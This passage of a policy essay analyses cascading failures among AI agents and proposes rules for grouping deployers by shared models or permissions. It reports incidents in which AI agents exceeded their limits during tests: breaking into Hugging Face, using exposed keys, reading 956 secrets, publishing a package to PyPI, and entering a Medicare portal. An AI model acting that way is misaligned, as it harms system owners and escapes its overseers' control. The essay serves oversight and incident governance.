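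PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic did not know about it until it reviewed the transcripts. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. The earliest incident dates from April, so at least 88 days passed before Anthropic gave notice.

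Anthropic's review is rare in giving a denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this can't be used like a failure rate from an engineering handbook. Four of the six runs came from one test scenario, in which the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. The runs were therefore not independent, and the figure depends heavily on how many times Anthropic repeated that scenario. The figure also describes models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. The incidents can't confirm either claim, because the safeguards were off.

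### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on health, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Only one portal was affected, and nothing suggests that the failure spread further.

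The case became a political issue because the government heard about the access so late. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who criticised OpenAI's response, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI says that it learned of the access only in August. Documents made public on 23 November contain a record of it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, but nobody saw the email for about 36 hours.

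These dates divide the delay into three parts. It took up to 55 days to discover the access, another 29 days to report it, and a day and a half to open the email. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have led to earlier discovery, a reporting deadline would have sped up the report, and an agreed emergency contact would have got the email opened sooner.

### Response times compared with an industrial site

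In 2009, inspectors mentioned five minutes as a good time for a first response, measured from the alarm to the arrival of help. The comparable figure for a software incident is the time from an alert to the first action to contain the damage.

Cloudflare's staff did well by this standard. They began investigating one minute after the automated test failed, although they needed about three hours to restore most traffic. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to stop the tests after the alert. Less than three hours into that period, its agents had already read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of the company's stores.

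The alert of 27 June led to a quick investigation but no action. Industrial emergency plans specify in advance who may shut down a plant and when. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time, much as a sprinkler works without waiting for the fire brigade. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have tested it.

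Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, their busiest day, or about 27 every five minutes, but the important steps were hours apart. Agents first obtained confidential data from a production machine at 04:38 UTC, first ran a command on one at 16:07, and gained control of several internal groups of machines at 22:43. A person who responded within an hour of the first step would have had time to prevent the others. This case therefore does not support the common assumption that people can't keep up with a failure among AI agents, at least when an alarm reaches them. More capable agents might well shorten the gaps.

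The faults with a shared cause spread much faster than anything the agents passed to one another. CrowdStrike's update affected millions of computers in just over an hour, while the message board took five days to attract 1,200 agents.

The largest delays came before anyone at the responsible company knew that something was wrong.

| Incident | Until the developer knew | Until it told the owner of the affected system |
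|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | at least 85 days | at least 88 days |
| Medicare portal | up to 55 days | 84 days |

An explosion at a chemical plant is obvious to the neighbours, but the agents caused no visible damage in any of these three cases. Of the organisations known to have responded, only Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own.

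### Whether an agreed exchange of information would have helped

An information exchange like the one Article 9 requires would probably not have prevented the outages. CrowdStrike's customers already knew that they depended on its software, and a warning during the 78-minute incident would have reached most of them too late. If hospitals and airlines had known earlier what a bad update could do, they might have prepared to repair computers by hand. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive, which would help more than exchanging documents. In the Cloudflare case, a list of shared suppliers would have helped businesses choose backups that did not depend on the same network.

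OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An announcement might have helped users identify the cause sooner, but they noticed the problem within two days anyway.

An exchange could have helped more in the Hugging Face case. On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI experiment used six Hugging Face access keys that were exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but a report at the time would have warned Hugging Face, more than six weeks before the breach, that OpenAI's agents could reach its site and use other people's keys there. However, an exchange can only pass on what its members know, and the leaders who would have had to send the warning were not aware of the pattern.

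OpenAI did exchange information with one neighbour. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the shared software service, about the flaw that agents had exploited. Two days later, agents got out through a different flaw that neither company knew about.

After the breach, each company had part of the explanation. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had files containing keys that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. They made the connection on 20 July, within a day of comparing their findings. If their security teams had already been in regular contact, they might have made it by 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before its agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI, which caused the accident, would have benefited most, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

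Anthropic and Irregular are the clearest case for agreeing beforehand to exchange information. They were already working together, and they needed to share whether the test machines could reach the internet. Confirming this in writing and checking it before each test would probably have prevented all three incidents. But no exchange could have included the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package, because nobody could have known in advance who would install it, so those owners depended on PyPI's automatic removal.

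Nobody would have listed Services Australia as a neighbour of OpenAI either. An agent can reach almost any public website, so a list of every possible target would be useless. The agency needed a developer that checked its agents' activity promptly and reported what it found. Australia has so far left such disclosure to the companies, but in November its government accepted a review's recommendation to make immediate reporting compulsory.

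Public disclosure can reach organisations that no domino group would have included. Anthropic had no part in the Hugging Face breach, and its incidents had different causes, but it found its own six runs three days after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April.

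## Rules that could apply the three industrial practices to AI

A public announcement is an unreliable warning because the company that caused the accident decides when to make it. Some laws leave companies less choice. As of December 2026, financial rules come close to identifying domino groups, the EU AI Act requires model providers to share some information, and banking rules require the largest banks to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. No law seems to combine the three practices for AI systems.

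### Suppliers that many financial firms share

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its rules on information and communication technology would normally cover a language model that a bank rents over the internet. Each firm must keep an up-to-date register of all its contracts for such technology services. This rule is quoted in *Request for Clarification on Article 28(3) of Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, a published question to the European Banking Authority.

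Before signing a contract, a firm must also consider whether it would become too dependent on one supplier. The European Union's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) lists two warning signs for important services: the supplier would be hard to replace, or the firm would have several contracts with it. A bank can check for both and still not know that 50 other banks rely on the same supplier.

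The EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and financial markets can find out, because they collect the registers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) explains how they identify critical suppliers, beginning with numerical tests. Only services that support a critical or important function count, and a supplier must meet all three conditions:

- In at least one category of firm, such as insurers, its customers make up at least 10% of the firms and hold at least 10% of the assets.
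- Its customers include banks and other institutions that matter to the whole financial system. Among banks, one of global importance is enough.
- At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it very difficult to switch.

Suppose an AI provider supports important work at 15% of EU insurers, but those insurers are mostly small and hold 8% of the sector's assets. The provider would not meet the first condition through its insurance customers.

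Supervisors then judge how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, whether the affected firms depend on one another, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as others. The supplier can submit a written statement before the supervisors decide. This process resembles the Italian procedure, in which a simple rule selects candidates for closer study. In Italy the operators would do that study themselves, but under DORA the supervisors do it, so a supplier cannot remove itself from the list.

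Supervisors can also designate a subcontractor. If an insurer buys a chatbot from a small software company that uses a large provider's model, they can designate the large provider. However, the regulation has no equivalent of the 1,000-metre default. When a firm doesn't know which model its chatbot uses, the provider's share looks smaller, whereas a cautious rule would make it look larger.

In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A year later the list still included no AI specialists such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future.

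One likely reason for their absence is that only important functions count. Most of the financial firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed used OpenAI's models, but a bank that uses them only to draft emails would not count. This restriction hides much of the dependence on AI, but it keeps the list short enough to supervise.

Shared suppliers are a source of trouble. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In Britain, third parties accounted for 27% of the incidents that firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority in 2025 (Mondaq, 2026, *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up*). Neither share measures how often one failure hit several firms at once, so neither can be used to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause.

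### The British regime for critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*. The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators.

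The regime took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury made its first four designations only in July 2026, naming Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the Treasury later added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine. The regulators oversee only those of each company's services that matter to the financial system.

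Designated suppliers must manage the risks to those services and keep the regulators and their client firms informed, especially during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can also make suppliers test how they would cope with particular scenarios. The client firms are still responsible for their own contingency plans.

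Both regimes group customers by their shared supplier, even if those customers have no contact with one another. This suits common-mode failures, because a fault at the supplier can affect all of its customers. It would miss a failure that spreads between a bank's agent and an insurer's agent that act on each other but run on different models. DORA's supervisors do consider whether important firms depend on one another, but only when those firms share a supplier.

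DORA also exempts financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms (Advisera, *Article 31*). A bank that sold its AI agent to 200 smaller banks might escape designation. The EU also has limited power over suppliers based elsewhere. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies, although the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

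Outside finance, the EU AI Act comes closest to counting dependent firms. When the Commission considers whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it presumes that the model has a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A designation brings extra duties for the model's provider, but the users are not listed or told about one another as a result.

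### Where an authority could draw a group

The British and European regimes start from contracts, but AI agents can affect each other without a contract. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the rules that bind every agent in a system, which helps show where an authority could draw the boundary of a group.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. An authority would not need to form a domino group, for much the same reason it does not form one for the tanks of a single refinery. It could require the organisation to map its own links and hold it responsible for the result.

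Under federated governance, several organisations agree to common rules, for instance on a marketplace where their agents trade. A group is easiest to define here because the members have already joined a shared arrangement. The authority could use the membership list as its preliminary group and ask the platform's operator to coordinate the exchange of information. Industrial parks with a management company work in a similar way. The authority would still have to check which members can affect which others, since two sellers may be connected only through the platform.

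In an open environment, agents interact on public infrastructure and nobody governs the whole system. No one has a list of participants, so an authority could not define a group of them in advance. It could still place duties on organisations that deploy agents, such as limiting what the agents may do and checking their activity promptly. It could also supervise services that many agents use, such as payment systems or software registries like PyPI.

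A system can change tiers without its operator changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer starts using an AI agent to deal with a company's chatbot, the company's system has gained an agent that the company does not control. An authority should therefore ask who can send messages to a system, since the operator may truthfully say that it built the system for people even if AI agents now use it.

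The tiers also leave out the coupling between organisations that use the same foundation model. Two hospitals may each control all their own agents, which puts both in the singular tier, yet run those agents on the same model. An authority that grouped systems only by tier would treat the hospitals as separate, even though a defect in the model could affect both.

### What the AI Act makes providers disclose

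The EU AI Act mostly requires a model's provider to give information to the authorities and to the companies that build products on the model. The provider must give those companies up-to-date documentation that covers the model's abilities and limits, how it interacts with other software, and, where relevant, the type and origin of its training data. The type and origin matter because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that another model wrote. But a general description might not name the model that wrote the data.

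The rules do not require the provider to announce an update before releasing it, and the financial firms at the AI Consortium found unannounced updates difficult. An organisation that only uses a finished product also depends on the seller to tell it what it needs to know.

Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their models may pose, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how to comply. It lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk that signatories should consider. A provider therefore has some reason to study how its own model behaves among other agents, but it has no duty to ask which AI systems its customers' neighbours run.

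The Act's reference to a chain reaction that could affect a whole city is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law's purpose and helps courts interpret it but does not create duties by itself.

Two other provisions come closer to domino analysis. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems, which include AI used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, will have to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with other systems. Their technical documentation will also have to describe, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. However, each provider documents only its own system. An authority that received documentation for two systems might notice that they affect each other, but it is not required to check.

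The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines who is responsible for risk within a provider. The Code divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A group of companies could divide responsibility the same way, so that one body might own the risk of a shared connection while another checks that the safeguards work. Companies don't currently have to decide among themselves who is responsible, much as nobody was clearly accountable for shared pipelines in many industrial parks.

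### Incident reports

Signatories of the Code must file an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian agency 29 days after learning of the access, so even a fifteen-day limit would have cut that delay by about half. The limit would not have shortened the time before OpenAI knew. A limit that starts when a company learns of an incident might reward it for not looking, unless another rule requires it to monitor its agents. It is also less clear whether the Code would apply to internal research models like those behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

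The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not necessarily to the owner of the affected system. DORA similarly requires financial firms to report major incidents to their supervisors, and it allows but does not require them to exchange information about cyber threats with one another. Under the British regime, by contrast, designated suppliers must report incidents in stages to both the regulators and the affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

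| Rule | Who identifies the group | Who must receive information | Must members inform one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, Article 9 | The competent authority | The authority, the other operators and the public | Yes |
| DORA | EU financial supervisors | The supervisors, and customers in some cases | No |
| UK critical third parties | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The regulators and the supplier's client firms | No |
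| EU AI Act and its Code | Nobody | The authorities and companies that build on the model | No |

Article 9 is the only rule in the table that requires one member of a group to tell another about a hazard before anything has gone wrong, so that both can change their plans. A customer of an AI provider might learn from the provider's documents that the model sometimes invents order numbers, but would not learn that a supplier's agent, built on a different model, accepts any order number that looks valid.

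### Charging an operator for harm elsewhere

None of these rules gives an AI operator a risk budget that includes the failures it causes in other companies' systems. DORA's supervisors can fine a critical supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but the fine does not depend on how much harm the supplier's failures cause. The AI Act does not require providers to state how much systemic risk is acceptable. Signatories of the voluntary Code must, but they can define that limit mainly by a model's capabilities. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum frequency of severe harm.

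Courts can make a company pay after an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system could claim compensation from its manufacturer. A company whose business suffered because of another company's agent could not use the directive and would have to rely on a contract or other national law. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a small developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a large cascade, and a victim might be unable to trace the cascade to its source.

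The extra capital that the largest banks must hold is the nearest working example of charging the source in advance. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores banks on their size, complexity, activity abroad, links with other financial institutions and how hard their services would be to replace. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital, generally an extra 1% to 3.5% of their assets, adjusted for risk.

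The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to others, not how likely the bank is to fail. In 2015 the US Federal Reserve justified its version of the surcharge by comparing a large bank with a smaller reference bank:

**large bank's chance of failure × harm from its failure = reference bank's chance × harm from its failure**

If one bank's failure would do four times as much harm as another's, its chance of failure must be a quarter as high, and the extra capital is supposed to lower the chance that far. In the example with five AI operators where only operator A's failures spread, this rule gives the same result as charging the source, because each of A's failures counts as 1.4 failures.

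The surcharge shows that regulators can charge for coupling without knowing the probability of escalation. The Basel Committee instead uses figures from banks' accounts and records. An AI regulator could count how many organisations depend on a system, and record what it is allowed to do to their systems and how long they would need to replace it. The score would be crude, but a company could check it.

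Nagaraj and Lee give a reason for a charge like this. In their model, firms that can infect one another spend too little on preventing attacks, because each firm pays the whole cost of its precautions while some of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the shortfall among real AI operators.

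Nagaraj and Lee also argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. Capital can absorb a bank's losses and may keep the bank from failing, but money in an AI operator's account does not prevent its agent from deleting a hospital's records. They replace the capital requirement with a calculation of how much containment an agent needs. A surcharge for AI could likewise consist of safeguards. For example, a developer whose agent has three business customers might update it for all of them at once, while one with 3,000 would have to release updates in stages and keep the old version ready.

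Two problems with the bank surcharge would probably recur for AI. Some banks shrink the figures behind their score at year-end, when they are counted, so in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year. An AI company could likewise disconnect its agents for the day of the count. A charge based on the number of customers might also push customers from one well-tested model to several poorly tested ones, which would reduce the largest shared failures but could increase the total number of failures.

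### A two-stage procedure for AI

No authority appears to have tried to group AI systems by how they could affect one another. The Italian procedure and DORA together suggest a way to do it. It would make sense to start in a sector that already has a register, such as banking, and to include only AI systems that support an essential service.

1. Each deployer files the model its system runs on, including any model inside a product it has bought. It also lists which outside systems its own may act on, which may act on its own, and whom to contact in an emergency.
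2. The authority forms a model group from deployers that use the same model for the same essential service. It forms a permission group from deployers whose systems may change one another's data, give one another instructions or spend one another's money.
3. Where information is missing, the authority assumes coupling. It treats a deployer that has not named its model as a user of the most common one, and a system with no list of permissions as able to do everything its login allows.
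4. Members of a permission group exchange the permitted actions, the checks on incoming requests and the name of the person who can cut the connection. Members of a model group deal with the provider, which tells them about known defects, planned updates and how quickly it can withdraw a version.
5. Members of a permission group test the connection with deliberate errors. They report the ways in which a failure could spread and what they have done about each, or declare that they found none. The authority then confirms or dissolves the group, and orders a joint test if the members disagree.
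6. Members repeat the steps that concern them after each major update.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent is allowed to order drugs from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler's agent is allowed to move deliveries in the hospital's calendar. The hospital and the wholesaler then form a permission group. If the local ambulance service uses the same model as the hospital, the two form a model group for emergency care. A blood laboratory that has not said which model it uses joins that group by default, and can leave by showing that it uses another model.

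In a test environment, the wholesaler sends the hospital's agent 300 false delivery changes, and none leads to a severe failure. The true probability that a false change causes one could still be as high as 1%, which may be too high if the agent handles thousands of changes a year. The hospital therefore requires a pharmacist to approve any change that would leave less than two days' stock. The authority confirms the group and records this requirement as one of the group's safeguards, so removing it would count as a major update.

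A useful definition of a major update would list types of change, such as a new model version, wider permissions, a new outside connection or the removal of a check, rather than depend on how much effect the company expects. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, and would presumably have classed it as minor. To keep reviews manageable, members could repeat only the tests on the affected connections, while the provider released the new version in stages.

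### Objections to the procedure

Companies may not want competitors to know which model they use or what their agents may do. This is fairly easy to handle for model groups, because members do not need to learn one another's names. The provider or the authority can pass on warnings, and DORA's registers already go to supervisors and not to competitors. Members of a permission group must know about each other anyway, since one has given the other access. A provider that also sells products that compete with its customers' is a harder case, because it could learn from their reports where their systems are weak. An independent body, like the cluster council proposed for chemical companies, might have to receive those reports instead.

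A register of which agents may act on which others would also help an attacker choose a target. The authority could record only the existence and type of each connection and leave the technical details with the two companies. The register should not contain passwords or access keys. Someone who stole even this sparse register could see which hospitals might fail together. This risk is hard to remove because the authority needs the same information to form the groups.

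It is hard to keep an official list of groups that change daily. Britain's process for designating a supplier takes about six months, including three in which the supplier can make its case, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. An AI agent might connect to a new service in seconds, but its permissions need not change that often. If an agent may order from any of 80 approved suppliers, the group consists of its deployer and those 80, whichever of them it uses on a given day. If it may deal with any website, no group could include everyone it might deal with, and the authority could only limit its actions or hold its deployer responsible.

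Permissions also describe what an agent is supposed to do. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a permission group would not have included Hugging Face. The procedure suits failures that travel through approved connections, such as a wrong order or a false cancellation. It would help against agents that break out of a test only if the two companies were already in contact for another reason.

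Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no provider that knows who the users are or can withdraw a faulty version. The AI Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Most of the procedure would still work, because the deployer files the information and a hospital that runs a downloaded model is as easy to find as one that rents a model. The authority would have to send the warnings itself, as it might for a recalled medical device. Each member would have to replace the model on its own, which could take weeks. Deployers that have modified the model might need a test to find out whether the defect affects their version. The procedure would not reach private users or anyone who ignores the duty to file.

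The last difficulty is the number of systems. The Seveso III Directive covers about 11,000 establishments, and there could be far more AI systems. Among 1,000 deployers there are 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to examine. But if each deployer's system may act on five others, there are at most 5,000 connections, and a computer could find the groups among them. Under DORA, thousands of firms file registers and supervisors designated only 19 suppliers, which shows how much a filter can reduce the work.

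A filter based on size leaves out small systems that could do great harm to a few others. For example, an agent that controls the oxygen supply for two hospitals would never reach 10% of any market. The authority could apply a threshold like DORA's to model groups, where the main concern is how many deployers would fail together. For permission groups, it could base the threshold on the worst action a system is allowed to take.
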